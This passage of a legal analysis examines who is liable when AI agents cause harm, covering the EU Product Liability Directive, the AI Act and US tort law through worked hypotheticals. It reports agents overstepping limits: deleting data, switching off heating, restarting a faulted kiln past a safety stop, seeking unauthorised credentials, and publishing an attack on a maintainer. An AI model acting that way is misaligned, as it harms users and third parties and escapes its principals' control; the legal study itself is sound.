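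Contract terms cannot limit the victim's claim. This rules out Burgess's suggestion that a tool operator can shift the risk through its terms and conditions, at least for the people and losses the directive covers. A court can still reduce the compensation if the victim was also at fault.

### The deleted photos and the burst pipe

In a hypothetical case, Ines Vogel, a translator in Cologne, uses a household agent that comes on the market in January 2027. The agent's builder has integrated a heating company's API and advertises that the agent manages the heating. Vogel connects her online storage herself by pasting an address and a token into the settings.

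Before leaving for six weeks, she asks the agent to free up storage space and keep the heating bill low. The agent deletes a folder of family photos and some of her translations, and buys a larger storage plan. Later it turns off the heating, and a pipe freezes and bursts, ruining the floor, a laptop and a printer.

| Loss | Amount | Does it count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovering photos from old phones and disks | €1,800 | Yes, private data |
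| Repairing the pipe and the floor | €12,000 | Yes, private property |
| Laptop for work and home | €1,200 | Yes, property in mixed use |
| Redoing the translations | €2,000 | No, professional data |
| Printer for work only | €500 | No, professional property |
| Larger storage plan | €900 | No, pure economic loss |

Vogel can claim €15,000 of her €18,400. Under the old rules, she would also have had to bear the first €500 of property damage, but Januschewsky notes that this deduction no longer applies. She may get very little for photos that nobody can recover, because the directive guarantees compensation only for material losses. National law decides whether she gets anything for their sentimental value.

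She can sue the agent builder as the manufacturer of the agent and the model provider as the manufacturer of a component. She might also be able to sue the heating company, because its API accepted an order to turn the heating off in freezing weather without keeping a minimum temperature. That could make the API a defective component of the agent, and the company's own control software a defective product. The company would answer that homeowners sometimes need to turn the heating off, for example to drain the system.

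Vogel's claim against the storage company is weaker. She connected its API herself, so the API is probably not a component within the builder's control. In that case, the storage company is liable only if its own software was defective. It kept deleted files for 30 days, which a court might well find long enough, even though Vogel was away for six weeks.

If the agent builder is outside the EU, Vogel can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A company that sells subscriptions directly from the United States may have neither. The directive then allows claims against fulfilment service providers, but these companies store and ship goods and have little to do with hosted software. An app store through which she bought the agent may be liable if it appeared to be the seller and fails to identify a responsible company within a month of her request.

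To claim for the water damage, Vogel would show her instruction, the heating records and the repair bills, then ask for the agent's logs. A request to keep the bill low does not ordinarily mean turning off the heating in freezing weather, so she has a good argument for a defect. Her claim for the photos is harder because freeing up space usually involves deleting something. She would have to argue that the public can expect an agent to ask before it deletes a family's photos. If she had switched off such a confirmation, the court could reduce her compensation.

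Assume the court holds the builder, the model provider and the heating company liable for the €13,200 of water damage, and only the builder and the model provider liable for the €1,800 spent on the photos. Liability is joint and several, so Vogel can collect all €15,000 from the builder. If her household insurer has already paid for the water damage, the insurer can take over that part of her claim.

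The builder can then seek recourse, but national law determines the shares. Suppose it assigns 50% of the water damage to the builder, 30% to the heating company and 20% to the model provider, and splits the photo loss 60 to 40 between the builder and the model provider. The builder can recover €3,960 from the heating company and €3,360 from the model provider, and bears the remaining €7,680 itself.

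A special rule could change this if the heating company is a small enterprise, broadly one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. The directive allows a small software maker to agree with the company integrating its software that the integrator will not seek recourse. Under such a waiver, the builder would bear €11,640. The size test includes linked companies, so a small subsidiary of a large group does not qualify.

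The waiver does not bind Vogel. If she collects the €13,200 from the heating company instead, the company can seek the others' shares, but the waiver rule does not let it recover its own €3,960. For that, it would need a separate promise from the builder to cover the amount. The final division of the loss can therefore depend on whom the victim sues.

### When a deployer becomes a manufacturer

Suppose a property manager had run the agent in Vogel's building. The manager would not be the agent's manufacturer, because a deployer that only uses someone else's agent does not count as one. Vogel could still recover her covered losses from the agent builder, and the builder's liability to her would not be reduced even if the manager had carelessly ignored a frost warning. The builder would have to rely on national law for any claim against the manager, because the directive's recourse rule covers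 only parties liable under the directive.

Vogel's own claim against the manager would also depend on national law, usually on contract or fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with fault-based claims but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Lawmakers are divided over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

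Some deployers count as manufacturers. A property company that offers tenants an agent under its own name is one, even if another firm built the software. A company that builds an agent for its own operations may also be one, because the directive also covers products that a company develops for its own use and puts into service commercially. Januschewsky is right that a tax adviser does not become a manufacturer by using ChatGPT. He also reasons that he does not put his self-built tools on the market because only he uses them, but whether this exempts him is less clear than he suggests.

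Under Article 8, a deployer can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying an existing product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it or putting it into service. What counts as substantial is defined by product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

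Changing ordinary settings should rarely meet this test. If a property manager turns on an automatic approval mode the builder provides, the builder has authorised the change, so it remains within the builder's control. A manager that retrains an open model to run boilers and removes its safeguards is much closer to a manufacturer. It can still escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part of the product it did not change.

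### Start date, updates and national laws

The revised directive's original text applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old directive covered products placed on the market before that date. Neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

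Which directive applies depends on when a product first became available in the EU, not on when it caused damage. An agent that first became available there in November 2026 remains under the old directive even if it deletes someone's photos in 2028. Its user would then face that directive's uncertainty about whether software is a product.

Updates complicate this rule because a substantial modification makes software a new product from the date of the change. Such modifications include changes that result from an AI system's continuous learning (Recital 40). A small correction to an old agent would not bring it under the new law, but adding the ability to control boilers probably would if the builder had not foreseen it in its initial risk assessment. A builder that had planned for this ability could argue that the modification was not substantial, even if it increased the risk.

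A new model may also be a new product in its own right. If an agent from 2025 starts using a model released in 2027, the new directive could apply to the model provider while the builder argues that its agent still falls under the old one. The claimant would need to know which version was running on the day of the accident, and would most likely find this in the builder's logs. The same dates matter for the ten-year limit on claims, which restarts after a substantial modification but not after a minor update.

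Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive into national law. According to Reed Smith's survey, less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had prepared draft laws and seven had taken preliminary steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* notes that Northern Ireland must implement the directive by the same deadline.

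A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so the new rules bind them only once a government has transposed the directive into national law. Vogel can rely on the German law. A consumer in a country that has missed the deadline would have to ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, as far as the national law's wording allows. If that failed, she might have a claim against the state for the late transposition, but she would have no claim against the agent builder under the new rules.

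## The EU AI Act's duties along the value chain

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives duties to model providers, agent builders and businesses that merely deploy an agent, which the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. The Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly, without national laws to transpose it. Public authorities enforce it, mainly through fines. Someone harmed by an agent can't claim damages under the Act, but can sometimes use a breach of its rules to support a claim under other law.

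### Roles in the agent chain

The Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission reasons that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for both apply to it. It calls its regulatory thinking about agents "only preliminary".

A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. People who use an agent privately, like Ines Vogel with her household agent, have no deployer duties. If PocketOS had been in the EU, the roles would have been these:

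| Company | Role under the Act | Duties with any agent | Further duties if the agent is high-risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (model provider) | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Document the model for builders | Agree in writing how it will help the agent's provider |
| Cursor (agent builder) | Provider of an AI system | Avoid prohibited practices, disclose that people are dealing with AI | Manage risks, build in logging and human oversight, have the system assessed |
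| PocketOS (deployer) | Deployer | Avoid prohibited uses, support staff in learning about AI | Follow the instructions, oversee and monitor the agent, keep logs |
| Railway (tool operator) | None, or third-party supplier | None | Possibly a written agreement with the agent's provider |

The Act also defines "operator", but the term covers providers, deployers, importers and a few others, not a company that only runs an API.

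### High-risk agents and the new dates

Most of the relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems. An agent is high-risk if its intended purpose is among the uses listed in Annex III, which cover eight areas such as recruitment, education and the administration of justice. Some AI systems in products that EU safety laws already regulate are also high-risk. Cursor's agent, which was working on car-rental software, belonged to neither group, and the wedding planner's agent wouldn't either.

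A general-purpose agent can be put to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, even if its builder did not intend them. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, such an agent is high-risk unless its builder explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if those materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. The draft also covers agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*.

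The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The delay includes Article 25, which sets out duties along the value chain, and Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties.

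*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national preparations were running late. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when these were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates.

A high-risk agent already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces this exception and the 2 August 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities. The exemption gives builders a reason to launch early, but it may not last long, since replacing an agent's underlying model could well count as a significant change.

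### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does one of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

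Suppose a recruitment agency buys a general office agent and uses it to rank job applicants, although the builder has excluded its use in recruitment. The agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system even if it never changes the code. It then has to run a quality management system, register the agent and complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the agent meets the Act's requirements. The agency can hardly do this without knowing how the agent works.

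Article 25(2) therefore normally requires the original builder to help, although the builder is no longer the provider of that particular system. The original text already required it to supply "the necessary information" and reasonable technical access. The European Commission's *Article 25* marks the 2026 amendments, which spell out what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
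- known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The information about failure modes could matter most in a lawsuit. If the builder had warned the agency that its agent confuses people with the same name, the agency would struggle to argue that such a mistake was unforeseeable. If the builder knew about the problem and didn't disclose it, the agency might have a claim against the builder.

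A builder does not owe this help if it has clearly specified that its agent is not to become a high-risk system, as the one in this example presumably has. But under the draft guidelines, a builder that excludes recruitment in its terms while advertising recruitment templates could be the provider of a high-risk system from the start, with all of a provider's duties.

### What model providers owe builders

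Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that integrate it documentation about its capabilities and limitations. The duty applies whether or not the resulting agent is high-risk, so Anthropic would have owed it to Cursor. It took effect in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

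Providers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce systemic risk, which means large-scale risk from those models. The European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can affect whether it is classed as posing systemic risk. Under a voluntary code of practice, providers also test such models as part of agents with tools. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the code requires every such provider to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. These rules cover harm on a far larger scale than the deletion of one company's database.

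### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) is the closest the Act comes to regulating tool operators. It covers third parties that supply AI systems, models, tools, services, components or processes that are "used or integrated" in a high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendments added "AI model" to the list, although a model could already have counted as a component.

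Suppliers that offer tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. A volunteer's open-source MCP server would qualify. A free web service usually wouldn't, because being free to use doesn't make it open source.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) considers an agent that connects to an outside service only at runtime. The service's operator may not know that a high-risk system is calling it, and the agent's provider may have had no chance to sign an agreement. The agent "uses" the service in the ordinary sense, but recital 88 describes inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", which suggests a deliberate choice by the provider.

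Schnurr proposes that the duty should apply only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. These suppliers would then obtain what they need from their own suppliers. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk use in their terms, unless their marketing or other conduct showed that they had accepted it. Schnurr writes in a personal capacity, but his paper is part of a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in limiting such duties.

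His proposal is practical but fits the text awkwardly. Paragraph 4 requires the parties to make an agreement, so applying it only to parties that already have a contract is odd. Tool operators could also avoid the duty by not contracting with agent builders. Still, the broadest reading would be unworkable, because every website that a high-risk agent might visit would need an agreement with the agent's provider.

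A better test might be whether the provider chose the tool in advance. Under this test, a recruitment agent that comes with a connection to a particular applicant database has integrated that database, but an agent that finds a website through a search has not integrated the website. The test would also resemble how the Product Liability Directive treats components. The Commission plans to issue guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

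In many agent chains, the tool operator contracts with the deployer. Railway's customer, for example, was PocketOS, not Cursor. On Schnurr's reading, such a contract normally wouldn't trigger paragraph 4, though it might if the deployer had itself become the provider and the contract concerned the high-risk system.

### Could this become a duty to enforce permissions?

The written agreement has to cover capabilities and technical access, so a provider could ask for more than documentation. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight, and Article 15 requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors, including errors from interacting with other systems. If an applicant database offers only tokens with full access, the provider of a recruitment agent might ask for a token that can read applications but not withdraw them, and perhaps for a way to undo a withdrawal.

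Schnurr would require suppliers to meet a request only if it is necessary for one of the provider's specific duties under the Act. He suggests giving more weight to a request the more the supplier's input affects the system's risks. An API that can end someone's job application affects those risks a great deal. The operator could reply that the provider doesn't need a narrower token because the provider can build an approval step into its own agent.

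Even if the operator agreed to the provider's request, it would only have to supply the agreed feature, not check whether each call matched the wishes of the agent's principal. The two companies could agree that the operator will block certain calls, but the operator would then owe that duty to the provider under their contract. Paragraph 4 alone is therefore a weak basis for a general duty to enforce permissions.

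### Oversight and logs

The Omnibus left deployers' duties in Article 26 unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to believe that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

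Deployers must also report serious incidents immediately. The definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to health or property and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, but it does not list lost data or money.

When an agent is as fast as the one at PocketOS, a person has to review its actions before it takes them. The builder therefore has to provide an approval step, and the deployer has to find someone who can use it properly.

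High-risk systems must also record events automatically. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. These rules do not require tool operators to keep logs, even though their records may be the only independent account of what the agent did. Logs kept for only six months may also be gone by the time a victim sues, since the usual limitation period in Germany is three years.

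### Why a breach gives no claim for damages

EU lawmakers designed the Act largely as product safety law, with requirements companies must meet in advance. *Haftung und KI* notes that this approach initially made liability a secondary concern. Under the Act, people can complain to an authority and, for some high-risk decisions, demand an explanation from the deployer, but no article entitles them to compensation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, by contrast, expressly entitles people to compensation for harm caused by a breach of its rules.

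The Deutscher Bundestag's *Maßnahmen der EU zur Regulierung von KI* (2025) explains that other law continues to apply alongside the Act. Some breaches of the Act could lead a court to presume a defect under the Product Liability Directive, but this presumption helps victims only against manufacturers. A victim who has no contract with the deployer usually has to sue it under national fault-based law.

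### A German claim against a deployer

Suppose that in 2028 Emre Kaya, a cook in Hamburg, applies for a hotel job through an agency that uses a new high-risk AI recruitment agent. The hotel has decided to hire him, but the agent confuses him with another applicant of the same name who has dropped out, and withdraws Kaya's application through the API of the hotel's applicant database. The hotel hires someone else, and Kaya loses €12,000 in pay before he finds another job.

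The builder's instructions require a trained person to approve every withdrawal. The agency had left this to an untrained temporary worker, who approved the withdrawal while answering the phones.

Kaya has suffered pure economic loss, so he can't use the Product Liability Directive. He also has no claim under section 823(1) of the German Civil Code, which protects life, health, property and similar rights but not a person's finances as such. Section 823(2) may help him, because it makes anyone who culpably breaches a law intended to protect another person liable for the resulting loss. That can include pure economic loss. Assuming he has no contract with the agency, he would have to establish the following:

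1. **Article 26 protects individuals.** The Act's aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights supports this. The agency would argue that public authorities are supposed to enforce the Act.
2. **It protects him against this kind of loss.** Job applicants are clearly among the people whom the rules for recruitment systems protect. A court might still decide that these rules protect them from discrimination, for example, but not from losing pay because of a mix-up.
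3. **The agency breached it.** An untrained reviewer falls short of both the instructions and the Act.
4. **The agency was at fault.** Negligence is enough, and ignoring written instructions is good evidence of it.
5. **The breach caused his loss.** He has to show that a trained reviewer would have noticed the mistake, perhaps because the two applicants had different dates of birth, and that he would otherwise have got the job.

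The first two points are the least certain, and no court has decided them under Article 26, which does not yet apply. Earlier rulings on diesel cars may help Kaya. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held that EU vehicle-approval rules did not protect buyers' financial interests in this way. In March 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that they did protect individual buyers of cars with illegal emission-control devices. The German court then allowed negligence claims under section 823(2), with damages of 5% to 15% of the purchase price.

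Those rules were also product regulation without an express right to damages. But they required manufacturers to give buyers a certificate that the car complied with the law, which created a direct link between manufacturer and buyer. Article 26 creates a weaker link by requiring deployers to inform people, such as job applicants, that they are subject to the use of a high-risk AI system.

Kaya would have less chance of succeeding against the other companies. The builder had provided an approval step and explained how to use it, so Kaya would need to find some other failure by the builder. The company that runs the applicant database had received a valid request and owed him no duty under the Act.

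Claims against deployers differ considerably within Europe. French law generally covers any loss caused by fault, including pure economic loss, so Kaya wouldn't need to show that Article 26 was meant to protect his finances. If the agent were not high-risk, he couldn't rely on Article 26 in France or Germany. The photographer in the wedding example couldn't rely on it for the same reason, so in Germany she would probably have to claim under section 823(1) for her lost files as damaged property.

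### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Kaya also needs evidence held by the agency and the builder, and German civil procedure gives him no general right to search the other side's records. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 would have left fault-based claims largely to national law but made them easier to prove. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have requested evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed causation.

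The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), the Commission published the formal withdrawal on 6 October and said it would consider a revised proposal or another approach.

The announcement followed a speech in Paris in which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that US opposition may have had an influence but that the proposal was already in trouble. Parliament's internal market committee considered the proposal "premature and unnecessary", according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Some lawmakers and member states tried to save it, according to *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*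 (Kroet, 2025).

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Her argument has some merit, since member states could have kept rules more favourable to victims. But withdrawing the proposal leaves existing differences in place, including the one between Germany and France.

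The resulting gap mainly affects claims against deployers. The Product Liability Directive has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions, but Kaya cannot use them against the agency. The withdrawn directive would have helped him get evidence from both the agency and the builder. It would not have let a court order disclosure from a tool operator that was neither a provider nor a deployer.

### Whether the Act suits agents

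*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act fits agents poorly because it assumes that AI systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that the companies involved have well-defined roles. It describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine. An improved version did much better than the first in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. An assessment before sale could easily miss such differences between workplaces.

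The article also criticises Article 15's requirement of "accuracy", which makes most sense when a task has a correct answer. An agent that allocates limited housing assistance may have to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, with no single correct result.

Staes-Polet (2025), in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, is more positive. He points out that the Act's rules for models apply to the underlying model, while its rules for systems can apply to the whole agent. He accepts that it is still an open question whether agents qualify as high-risk, but expects that many uses will.

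These views are compatible, because the Act can apply to an agent even if some of its requirements are difficult to apply. They also come partly from the same research, since Amin Oueslati co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents* and, with Staes-Polet, an earlier report on the subject. The difficulty matters in court because a claimant who relies on Article 15 has to show what level of accuracy was appropriate for the agent's task. Kaya's case under Article 26 is easier to prove on this point, since he only has to show that the agency used an untrained reviewer.

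## US tort law on agent makers and deployers

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's Product Liability Directive or AI Act. Victims usually sue under state tort law, which judges have developed case by case and which varies by state. Courts often consult the Restatements, which are summaries of that case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars.

In a hypothetical case, a pottery studio in Sacramento uses an AI agent to run its office and its internet-connected kiln. One Friday night the kiln stops itself because of a sensor fault. The owner has told the agent to have the pots ready for Saturday's market, so the agent clears the fault and restarts the kiln through the kiln company's API. The kiln overheats and starts a fire, which spreads next door and destroys $900,000 worth of violins belonging to a dealer, Ruth Adler.

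The studio is the deployer, and the kiln company is the tool operator. Two other companies supplied the agent and its model. Adler has no contract with any of them.

### Is an agent a product?

Product liability covers products but not services. The 1998 Restatement on product liability defines a product as a tangible thing, but includes other items if people buy and use them in a similar way. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that courts have sometimes treated software that provides information as a service. The argument that an agent is a service is strongest when the maker runs the system itself and charges for the output, as many agent builders do. Herbosch still expects courts to classify agents as products, because they have usually interpreted the tangibility requirement generously.

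The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after allegedly becoming obsessed with chatbots on the Character.AI app, and his mother sued. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that strict product liability could not apply because software is not a tangible good. A federal court rejected that argument on 21 May 2025. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains that the court treated the app as a product as long as the alleged defect lay in the app's design rather than in the ideas the chatbot expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) connects this reasoning with earlier rulings on social media platforms.

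*Garcia* is a modest precedent. The court decided only that the claim could proceed, assuming the mother's allegations were true. According to scenarica in *The Warning Label*, the court refused the defendants permission for an early appeal, and the case settled before an appeals court could review it.

Later cases have not settled the question either. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, a procedural step that did not decide the merits, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Another federal court refused to dismiss or pause a suit claiming that ChatGPT provoked a murder-suicide, as reported in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI had asked for the dismissal or pause while it dealt with a related case in state court, so the refusal does little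 to settle whether ChatGPT is a product. In September, OpenAI asked a Florida court to throw out a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

These suits all concern things a chatbot said to someone. Adler's claim would be simpler in one respect, because restarting a kiln expresses no idea and so the builder could hardly invoke free speech. PocketOS would have the same advantage, but it would face a different problem under the economic loss rule because there was no injury or physical damage.

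### Design defects and warnings

Under the 1998 Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Adler could propose an agent that cannot clear a safety fault until a person approves. That change costs little and leaves the rest of the product just as useful. An agent that asked permission for every email would be a poor alternative because it would lose most of its advantages. Herbosch similarly argues that, at some stage of training, further improvement costs more than the harm it prevents.

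Some courts instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents in *Raine*, one of the cases against OpenAI, rely on this test. It may suit Adler too, since most people would expect software to leave a safety stop alone. The test is less helpful when an agent makes an obscure technical choice that consumers have no particular expectations about.

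Neither test makes a maker liable for every error. The rule for manufacturing defects is stricter, because a product that departs from its intended design is defective even if the maker took all possible care. Herbosch suggests that flawed training data could count as a manufacturing defect. This would help victims in principle, but Adler would have to find the flawed data and show that it led to the restart, which would be very hard with a model trained on much of the internet.

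A product can also be defective because it lacks adequate warnings. The maker must generally warn the people who use or oversee the product, so the builder could satisfy this duty by warning the studio, even though Adler would never see the warning. OpenAI made this kind of argument publicly in response to the *Winters* lawsuit, when a spokesperson said that under ChatGPT's terms, users should not rely on it as their sole source of medical guidance, according to scenarica. But under the Restatement, a warning does not substitute for a reasonably safe design. If the builder could easily have blocked the restart, warning the studio that the agent might restart the kiln was probably not enough.

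### A general model inside another company's agent

The company that supplied the model did not design the kiln agent. Under the Restatement, the supplier of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

- The component was itself defective, and that defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

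Under the rule, a company that sells non-defective switches does not have to check every machine its customers build. A model provider that sells access to a general model and publishes documentation is in much the same position. If its engineers helped the builder adapt the model and write the kiln controls, the second situation becomes plausible.

In *Garcia*, the mother sued Google even though it did not sell the Character.AI app. She alleged that Google had contributed to the underlying model and had substantially participated in integrating it into the app. The court let her pursue Google as the maker of a component. Few model providers are that closely involved with each customer, so the ruling would not automatically extend to Anthropic's relationship with Cursor.

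It is harder to establish whether the model itself was defective. The same model's behavior in other agents would be useful evidence. The fault is probably in the model if it often overrides safety stops whatever software surrounds it, but probably the builder's if this happens only in this agent, where the builder described the restart tool as "resume job" and never mentioned faults. At PocketOS, the agent looked for a credential that nobody had given it. If Claude had done the same in other companies' agents, PocketOS would have a better case against Anthropic.

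Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, points out that the component rule was made for parts chosen in advance. An agent may hand a task to another company's agent, which calls a third. It is then unclear whether the first agent's builder counts as the assembler of a product whose parts it never selected. A model is an easier case because the builder normally chooses it, or at least offers it to customers. The comparison with a switch is still imperfect because a provider that runs the model on its own servers can keep changing it after the sale.

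### The deployer's carelessness

Adler's claim against the studio would normally be for negligence. People generally owe others reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm, and using an AI agent does not change this. Herbosch notes that for other kinds of harm, a deployer's duty depends on its relationship with the victim.

Adler could criticise the studio's choice of agent, its instructions and its supervision. An office agent may have been unsuitable for a kiln. The owner set a deadline but no limits. She also left remote restarts switched on overnight, when nobody was there to check the kiln.

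Courts sometimes assess such precautions with Judge Learned Hand's formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose that restarting the kiln unattended after a fault carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $900,000 fire. The expected loss is $900 and sending someone to check the kiln costs $60, so the studio should have sent someone.

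Herbosch argues persuasively that the law requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. The studio therefore would not have a good defense in saying that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, since a fire is a foreseeable result of running a faulty kiln. But he would slightly relax the standard of care for people who have to watch an agent do routine work for hours, because nobody can stay alert indefinitely.

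Yao describes a case from February 2026, when a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom, including to blog, and had not reviewed the post. In Yao's view, the operator's liability depends on how much autonomy they knowingly granted the agent and whether they ignored warning signs.

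But a careful deployer can still cause harm. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties. If the studio had taken every sensible precaution, Adler would have no negligence claim against it, even though it chose to use the agent and profited from it.

### Treating the agent like an employee

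*Respondeat superior* would help her. This rule makes an employer liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their work, however carefully the employer chose and supervised them. If a studio assistant had carelessly restarted the kiln, the studio would have to pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, discuss the case for applying the rule to AI. Without such a rule, a company could reduce its liability by replacing staff with software.

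Agency law makes it difficult to hold a deployer liable for an AI agent's actions without showing fault, because it requires an agent to be a person. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) says that a computer program cannot be an agent and treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it. The deployer is still responsible for how it uses the program, but normally only if it was careless.

*Respondeat superior* is also hard to apply to AI agents because it transfers liability for an employee's tort, and software can't commit a tort because it owes nobody a duty of care. A court would have to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been negligent. That question is easy to answer in a case about a kiln with a known fault, but the answer is less clear for mistakes that no human would make, such as confusing two files because of an invisible character in their names.

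A legislature could solve both problems by making deployers liable whenever their agents do something that would have been negligent if a human employee had done it. It would not have to classify software as an employee to do this.

### Yao's and Herbosch's tests

Yao would have courts examine the particular step that caused the harm and answer four questions from the agent's log:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
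2. Do the agent's recorded subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and permissions?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by being irreversible or affecting a third party?

If the agent pursued the user's goal by unauthorised means, Yao compares it to an independent contractor. A business that lets a contractor choose its own methods is generally not liable for them, so liability should fall on whoever gave the agent such unrestricted capabilities. If the agent pursued a new goal of its own, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", who leaves the job for private purposes. Under this comparison, the user is not liable for the agent's conduct, and the developer is strictly liable for a design defect.

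The restart served the owner's goal but was dangerous to others, and nobody confirmed it, so it belongs in the contractor category. A court would still have to decide whom to hold liable, since the builder gave the agent the ability to clear faults and the studio connected it to a kiln. PocketOS and Cursor could likewise dispute who made the deletion possible.

The analogies are also weakened by the fact that a human contractor or employee remains personally liable, whereas software cannot pay damages. Excusing the user is therefore fair to the victim only if someone else must pay. Yao relies on strict liability to ensure this, but US design-defect claims are often close to negligence claims.

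Yao proposes a more useful standard for agent makers, under which a reasonable agent would get confirmation before high-risk actions, disclose uncertainty, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goals and keep tamper-evident logs. If logs were missing, a court could draw conclusions against the company that controlled them. Yao acknowledges that the standard is untested in practice and that users may get used to approving everything.

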